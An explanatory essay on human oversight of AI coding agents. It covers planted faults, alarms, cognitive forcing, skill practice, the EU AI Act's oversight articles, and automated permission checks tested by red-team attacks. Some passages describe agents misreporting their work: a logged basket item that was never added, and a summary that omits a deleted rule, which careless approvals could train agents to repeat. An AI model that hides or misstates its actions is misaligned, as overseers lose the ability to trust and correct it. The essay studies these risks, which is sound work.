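Real bombs are too rare for anyone to measure easily whether threat image projection helps officers find them, so its wide use at airports doesn't prove that it does. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe it as a way to measure officers' performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, point out that some of the projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. Officers who learn to spot artificial images may not get better at spotting real threats. A fault that a colleague adds to an agent's code might stand out in the same way, so it would be better to reuse mistakes that the agent really made.

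Bainbridge knew of proposals to overcome vigilance problems by adding artificial signals, but warned that making the computer fail more often on purpose would be a mistake because the operator would then stop trusting it. Airports mostly avoid this problem because the images of bombs they project onto X-rays of bags don't make the machine look unreliable. A planted fault in an agent's work makes the agent look unreliable, at least until somebody explains it, so telling the reviewer immediately after her decision that the fault was planted should limit the loss of trust. Some loss of trust might be welcome in a reviewer who trusts the agent too much, but not in one who responds by redoing all its work.

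Mitchell and colleagues call planted faults canaries, and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or more training. None of the studies described here tested such a programme on people supervising agents. The closest evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, where people fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, perhaps partly because they now expected a trap. In the same experiment, alertness after a visible failure did not always last, so a team would probably have to keep planting faults. Preparing and reviewing these faults takes time, and the team needs a reliable way to remove any that reviewers miss before they affect customers.

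### Alarms, and tests of the alarms

Bainbridge thought that people who must notice a rare event quickly need artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but she warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse operators. Permission prompts create a similar problem when nearly every action triggers the same prompt.

A more selective system interrupts the user only for certain actions, such as irreversible ones, or when the agent is unsure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both among the forms of oversight in use. It also describes two kinds of request in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. For simple requests, the user confirms the proposed action. For others, the agent returns control so that the user can change the details or add information before anything happens, which shows the user that a quick "yes" isn't enough.

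How well a system identifies the cases that need human review can matter more than small differences in its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's, about a quarter less. The second system was presumably better at sending people the cases it would have got wrong.

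Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails still applies. Adding a second alarm doesn't solve the problem, because it can fail too. A team can regularly test the alarm in an isolated environment by giving it an action it should stop. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar tests of the agent. For example, someone can delete a file, ask the agent to summarise it, and see whether the agent says it can't. They also suggest comparing the agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions. These tests take little effort, but they cover only the failures that someone thought to test for.

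### Taking the task back for a while

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a remedy for the complacency that Parasuraman's earlier experiments had found. In three 30-minute sessions, participants again steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while automation watched the engine gauges. Midway through the second session, one group had to watch the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only participants who had been detecting too few of the automation's failures had to do this. A control group kept the automation throughout.

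All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups later did ten minutes of manual work, which was assigned to people based on their performance in one group and to everyone in the other. Both groups then detected significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was running again.

The manual period took only a ninth of the total time, and the improvement continued after it ended. It is unclear why the manual period helped. People may have relearned what a failure looked like, or the change may simply have made them more alert. Hilburn cautions in *Dynamic decision aiding* that most of the evidence for passing tasks back and forth between people and automation comes from control and monitoring tasks.

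A programmer who takes over from an agent for ten minutes may spend all that time working out how far it had got. She would probably need to take back a whole task, such as fixing one fault from the first report to the finished repair. This should also update her knowledge of the project, a purpose that ten minutes of watching the gauges did not have to serve. Researchers have not yet shown that taking back a task makes her better at reviewing the agent's next change.

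### Fewer and larger decisions

A user can give more thought to one question about a plan than to each of 20 questions about commands. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than permission requests, although that doesn't prove they catch more mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents the related changes together.

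Bainbridge's more demanding advice was that if an operator has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. For a coding agent, that could mean making several small changes, each with one purpose, instead of one large change, though the company would then lose some of the speed it bought the agent for.

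Reviewing plans has had disappointing results so far. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks such as planning a trip, then followed the agent as it carried out each step. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues report in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that this involvement did not lead people to trust the agent appropriately. The agent in the 2025 study ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model at the time, so its plans may have been worse than a current agent's.

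Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make an agent's finished work easier to check. They ran three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two.

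The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. The final interface therefore set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old interface.

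The last study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Still, its result is a reason to be cautious about judging a review screen by how quickly people finish or how sure they feel afterwards.

### Committing to a view first

Psychologists call measures that make people think before accepting a suggestion "cognitive forcing". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to replace.

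Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

| | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Had to choose, wait or click first | 48% | 27% |
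| Had no AI | – | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to choose, wait or click more than tripled their share of right answers, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion. Forcing did not improve results over all the questions: people found the right ingredient 57% of the time, against 56% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. These averages imply that forcing lowered their accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right, perhaps because they sometimes rejected good advice.

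The gain and the loss nearly cancelled out here because the AI was wrong so often. If an agent is wrong once in 100 decisions, applying the same measure to every decision would probably do more harm than good, unless a missed mistake is much worse than a needless objection. This is a reason to save such measures for risky decisions, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing with questions like "what evidence would change your mind?"

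On average, users liked the forcing interfaces about as much as those without forcing, though they rated the forcing interfaces as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Only people who enjoy hard thinking liked the forcing interfaces significantly less, and they also gained the most from them. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least.

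*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to AI-made plans for writing tasks. The 214 participants did five tasks, three of which had an error in the plan. Before judging the result, some participants answered questions about what each step assumed, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered none.

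People who had answered questions about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who had answered questions about changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who had answered none. However, in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and people, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who had answered the questions about assumptions as for people who had answered none. Participants thought the questions about changes were more helpful. These results are too contradictory to justify adding either set of questions to an agent's plans.

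Requiring people to write their own answer before seeing the AI's can also backfire when the requirement is lifted. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), the requirement did not protect people from the AI's invented content, and they relied on the AI more when they didn't have to answer first, possibly to save effort. So a team that sets this requirement only for risky changes should check whether people rely more on the AI for the other changes.

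In a lighter version, a reviewer could write down what a change must do and what it must not break before she opens it. For the shop, one line would be that coupons must not work on sale goods. This would take a few minutes and is untested, but it might help with the most common failure in *Looks Fine to Me*, where people checked the work but not the part that mattered.

### Keeping the skill

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If this suggestion is "laughable," she wrote, the company must provide simulator practice. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people regularly do their own work without AI.

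The Boeing pilots had much more trouble navigating than steering by hand. A developer who practises without an agent should therefore spend the time diagnosing faults and deciding how to repair them, since slow typing matters much less. Nobody knows how many hours of practice are enough.

The time a developer loses by practicing without an agent depends on how much time the agent saves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, so learning a new library without one might take almost no extra time. If an agent lets a developer work twice as fast, she loses an hour and a half by working three hours without it. If it lets her work four times as fast, she loses two and a quarter hours. The time lost to practice therefore grows as agents improve, which is also when supervisors get the least practice from the agents' mistakes.

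A simulator for code reviewers could be simple. Bainbridge pointed out that a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. A reviewer doesn't need fast reactions, so an old copy of the project would do, with a fault that the trainer knows about and the trainee has to find.

Some evidence from airport security is encouraging. Schwaninger and Wales reported that officers' detection improved over a year of training on software that adjusted its difficulty to their progress. But faults in software vary much more than the shape of a gun. The Boeing pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better on the faults the researchers introduced, so a team should keep changing the exercises. None of the research described here tested whether such practice helps people supervise agents.

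### Time and reasons to check

A skilled and rested reviewer may still skim if her manager counts only finished tasks. Mitchell and colleagues adopt a principle from Sterz and colleagues that supervisors must want to do the job well, gain something by doing it well, and be competent to do it. They recommend removing targets that reward volume and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the work is approved.

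An agent's user can't easily meet the last condition, because she is usually the person who wants the work finished. A second reviewer doesn't have that conflict but needs time to learn what the change is for.

Better incentives would probably help people who supervise AI agents, since attention declines less when people are more motivated, but researchers have not tested this. A small reward is probably not enough. Buçinca and colleagues paid a $3 bonus to the best performer in each batch of participants, and people still followed about half or more of the AI's wrong choices.

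A supervisor's other work matters too. Bainbridge described monitoring without the skill to take over as one of the worst types of work, "very boring but very responsible". She cited a preliminary study in which control room operators with more varied activities had a stronger feeling of achievement. This is only a correlation, but it supports making supervision only part of a developer's day.

Rewarding people for each fault they report would encourage false alarms. A fairer score would count both the planted faults a reviewer catches and the sound changes she rejects, but to calculate it, the company has to record how she works.

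### Measuring the supervisor

The two measures that Mitchell and colleagues mark as new both involve such records, and neither has been tested. One tracks whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, on the theory that someone who stops asking questions is no longer checking the work. The other tracks changes in the agent's style as its user tires. If its answers become more confident or easier to skim, the agent may be adapting to weaker checking or encouraging it.

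Other measures in the group have precedents. A company can track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether people disagree with the agent less over time. Neither sign is conclusive, because a better agent would also lead to shorter reviews and fewer disagreements.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a company could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. A reviewer who knows that her manager is timing her can leave the window open while she makes tea, ask a question she doesn't need answered, or reject something harmless once a day. These tricks would take up her time and make the records useless.

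Planted faults are harder to fake, but they give only a rough measure of one person's performance. If a developer gets one a week and catches six out of eight, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 97%. If a team of six catches 36 out of 48 over the same eight weeks, the range is roughly 60% to 86%. Differences between individual developers' scores would mostly reflect luck, so a manager couldn't rank them reliably. The pooled figure is more informative and less intrusive for individuals, and the company could promise not to use it in appraisals.

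### A week for a coding team

The schedule below is for an invented team of six developers who each work 40 hours a week and review about 25 agent-written changes. It leaves out the time they would spend reviewing anyway.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Team hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts only for risky actions, and a weekly test of the automated check | Approval fatigue, and an alarm that has stopped working | 1 |
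| For five large tasks each, ten minutes to review the plan and write down what the change must not break | Not understanding the change | 5 |
| Two review sessions a day of up to 45 minutes, with five minutes after each to switch to other work | Fading attention | 5 |
| One planted fault per developer, with immediate feedback | Missing rare faults | 3.5 |
| Three hours each of work on the same project without an agent | Loss of skill, and outdated knowledge of the project | 9 |
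| A two-hour exercise once a month on an old fault, including preparation | Difficulty diagnosing faults | 3.5 |
| A second reviewer for the three riskiest changes | Wanting to finish more than wanting to check | 2 |
| Total | | 29 |

The total is about 12% of the team's 240 hours. The largest item is nine hours, assuming that agents let the developers work twice as fast. It would be 13.5 hours if they worked four times as fast. Each planted fault takes 20 minutes to prepare and 15 minutes to review and discuss. The monthly exercise takes 12 hours of the developers' time and three hours of preparation, or about 3.5 hours a week.

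The schedule combines measures that researchers have mostly tested separately and on other kinds of work, so a team should treat it as a trial. The team could start by only planting faults for a month, then see whether the catch rate rises as it adds the other measures.

A team that can spare only ten hours should probably keep the test of the automated check, the plan reviews and the planted faults, which together take nine and a half hours. In the experiments on agents, people missed silent defects more often because they checked the wrong thing than because they grew tired. But dropping the work done without agents would be risky, because the team might not notice the loss of skill until an agent failed and somebody had to take over.

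## Should safety rules still rely on a human in the loop?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's page on *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Overseers must be able to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", "remain aware" of automation bias, override a system's output, and stop the system safely.

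Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. It must build in oversight measures or tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which measures to take. According to the European Commission's page on *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this applies yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These systems include those used for biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. An agent that edits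 an online shop's code would not normally count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants could.

A provider could do much of what Article 14 requires without helping anyone catch more mistakes. For example, it could warn overseers about automation bias, but people who know about the bias still follow wrong advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias, and that testing for compliance will be complex.

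Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest with systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That rule doesn't apply to police or border control where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Should oversight have to prove itself first?

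*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require of them.

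His evidence comes mostly from software that makes predictions to help someone decide. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Other studies found that automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

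Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm, because they make flawed systems seem acceptable and shift the blame when those systems fail. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents could become "moral crumple zones" in the same way, taking the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely.

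Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify using it at all and show that people can oversee it. Researchers would test the oversight in a laboratory, first with ordinary people and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, similarly proposes that rules require a demonstrated ability to override a system, not just a reviewer's presence.

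Green is right that companies should bear the burden of proof. If a company says its system is safe because people will catch the errors, it should know how many they catch. Anthropic measured this in a test with 1,053 testers, and human approval failed badly.

Green's evidence about people is harder to apply to agents. An official usually cannot check a prediction about a defendant at the time, whereas a user can often test an agent's work. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His tests of oversight would be harder to run on an agent that does thousands of different tasks than on software that supports one decision, but a deployer could still test oversight of the few tasks where a mistake would do the most damage.

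### Redesign the agent or replace the approver?

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's capabilities. They think current agents show people whatever the system can easily display and leave them to find the problem in it.

Passi and Singh make more specific recommendations, although Passi co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent. They recommend that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. An expert doing high-stakes work would get detailed records, while a novice might get alerts and simple summaries. Organisations that use agents should insist on access to the records of any incident and the right to an independent review. They should also decide in advance who can halt an agent or revoke its access, and give those people time to do the job.

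The advice to builders is plausible but needs testing, since the clearer display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried did not make people meaningfully more accurate. The advice to deployers depends less on what people notice on a screen, because someone with the authority to revoke an agent's access can limit the damage even if they learn of it from an alarm or a customer.

Anthropic responded to the failure of approval prompts by removing most of them. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started by default in auto mode, which uses an automated check instead. In an October update, it said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

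The best argument for the automated check is that it caught far more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test than people did. Many users had also stopped answering prompts, so without it they would often have had no check.

There are also good arguments against it. The check can compare an action with the user's request, but it may miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. With fewer prompts, users also have fewer chances to see what the agent is doing. Anthropic had an interest in the result, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison.

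The change also gives people more finished work to review. Anthropic reports that business users in auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though part of the difference may come from the kind of people who choose that mode. A reviewer who works the same hours would have a fifth less time for each pull request. Some customers also now run agents overnight and review the results in the morning. Reviewing suits people better than answering prompts, but reviewers in *Looks Fine to Me* still missed most of the silent defects.

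Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and they may well do better than its testers, who did badly. The testers had to notice one dangerous command in a stream of ordinary ones, while someone who sits down to review a risky change already knows that it deserves attention. Anthropic has not published a test of whether such reviewers do better.

### Control without constant approval

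In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "human in the loop" to mean that a person must approve every action a system takes. They consider this an extreme form of oversight. It removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the person ends up approving actions without properly checking them or a less safe competitor wins.

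There are many ways to keep control besides a human in the loop, and several come from older kinds of engineering. Auditors can test a system before and during its use. A circuit breaker can stop it automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that a person who notices a mistake late can still undo it.

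In the online shop, an agent without access to the live customer database can't delete it, however inattentive its user is. If the agent tries to publish the customer list, an automated check may well block it. But when the agent deletes the rule about sale goods, it is editing a file it is allowed to change. Although anyone can reverse the deletion, none of these safeguards would help until someone realised that the shop needed the rule.

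Mitchell and colleagues' proposals therefore matter most for mistakes like the deleted rule, which only a person who knows the business is likely to recognise. They would be a poor way to protect the database, since limiting the agent's access works even when everyone is tired. The two approaches are mostly compatible, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limits on what an agent may do without approval.

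They disagree more about how much people must supervise an agent while it runs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list an agent's possible failures in advance, so somebody has to judge its actions as it works. Narayanan and Kapoor would have people step in when monitoring shows something is wrong. The experiments on attention and approval favour Narayanan and Kapoor's approach for routine actions, but it works only if someone has specified what counts as wrong.

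Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to control AI mainly because of market forces, since badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. This argument is less convincing when the harm falls on someone else or takes months to appear. They acknowledge that companies have often neglected safety when others suffered the consequences, and they support regulation for that reason.

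### Could careless approvals train worse agents?

Mitchell and colleagues worry that weak oversight could make agents worse. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users disapprove. If a developer treats approval as a sign of good work, careless approvals could train an agent to repeat its mistakes.

The shop's agent could report that it removed the rule about sale goods because the rule blocked the coupon, or it could report only that it fixed the coupon and that all tests pass. A careful owner would look at the code and reject the edit either way. A hurried owner would reject the edit if the summary mentioned the deletion and approve it otherwise. Training on the hurried owner's decisions would therefore reward the agent for leaving out the deletion. Later summaries would then be easier to approve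 without thinking, which would make the owner's feedback even worse.

This could happen without any developer intending it, whenever people approve work they would have rejected if they had examined it. As indirect support, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that flattered them. But they call the loop "potential" and report no experiment showing it happen with agents.

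Researchers could test this feedback loop by training one copy of an agent on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then seeing which copy hid more problems. The loop also depends on developers using people's approvals in training. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards feedback from AI models, which they see as weakening human correction. This shift might also weaken the feedback loop, unless those models had learned the same preferences from people.

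### Three objections

Some people think the effects on attention and skill are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise. They also cite users' own reports of mental decline and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI.

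The comparison with search engines is weak. The brain study is also weak evidence about supervision, because writing an essay is a different task. The objection is partly right about skill, since the research on doctors doesn't show lasting damage. But adapting may not help with oversight, because experienced users turn off more prompts and, in *Looks Fine to Me*, were no better at fixing the silent defects.

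Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting schedule or a reviewer's lack of skill. Green cites studies that support this reply, including one in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at correcting its errors. The reply also weakens some of Mitchell and colleagues' own proposals for better interfaces. Tools that produce new evidence seem more promising than tools that explain. For example, a program that tries a coupon on every sale item would expose the shop's defect whether or not the owner understood the code.

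The third objection is that better-aligned models, which do what people want more reliably, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such models and that safety rules apply now. They also argue that some failures are unavoidable in a system that serves people with conflicting needs. This seems true of the shop, where even a perfectly obedient agent could break a rule it had not been given.

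Better models would still weaken the case for having a person approve every action. Suppose dangerous actions fell to one in 100,000, and a user answered 100 prompts every working day. She would see a dangerous action about every four years and, if she did as well as Anthropic's testers, stop one roughly every 29 years. That would hardly justify the interruptions, although it might still be worth reviewing the few actions that could do irreversible harm.

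### Who supervises the automated check?

An automated check needs supervision too, because it will miss some dangerous actions. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 actions, the check allowed 9,941, one of which was harmful. A person who inspected 100 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Someone supervising the check would therefore find harmful actions even less often than someone supervising the agent directly.

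People can supervise an automated check by testing it regularly instead of watching it. If it missed ten of 100 harmful test actions, its true miss rate for actions like those would probably be between about 5% and 18%. Testers work in much better conditions than Bainbridge's operators did, because they can take their time, they know the right answers, and they don't have to stay alert for a rare event.

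Outsiders can also run these tests. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test its check with simulated attacks, some of which Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic improved the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

An automated check moves part of the supervision from users to specialists, who have more time and training for it. It also concentrates the risk, because a weakness in the check could affect everyone who relies on it, whereas a user who wrongly approves a command usually endangers only her own project. As the check improves, the specialists will get less practice with real failures, like the operators Bainbridge described. Users still have to deal with the actions the check blocks and the defects it was never designed to find.
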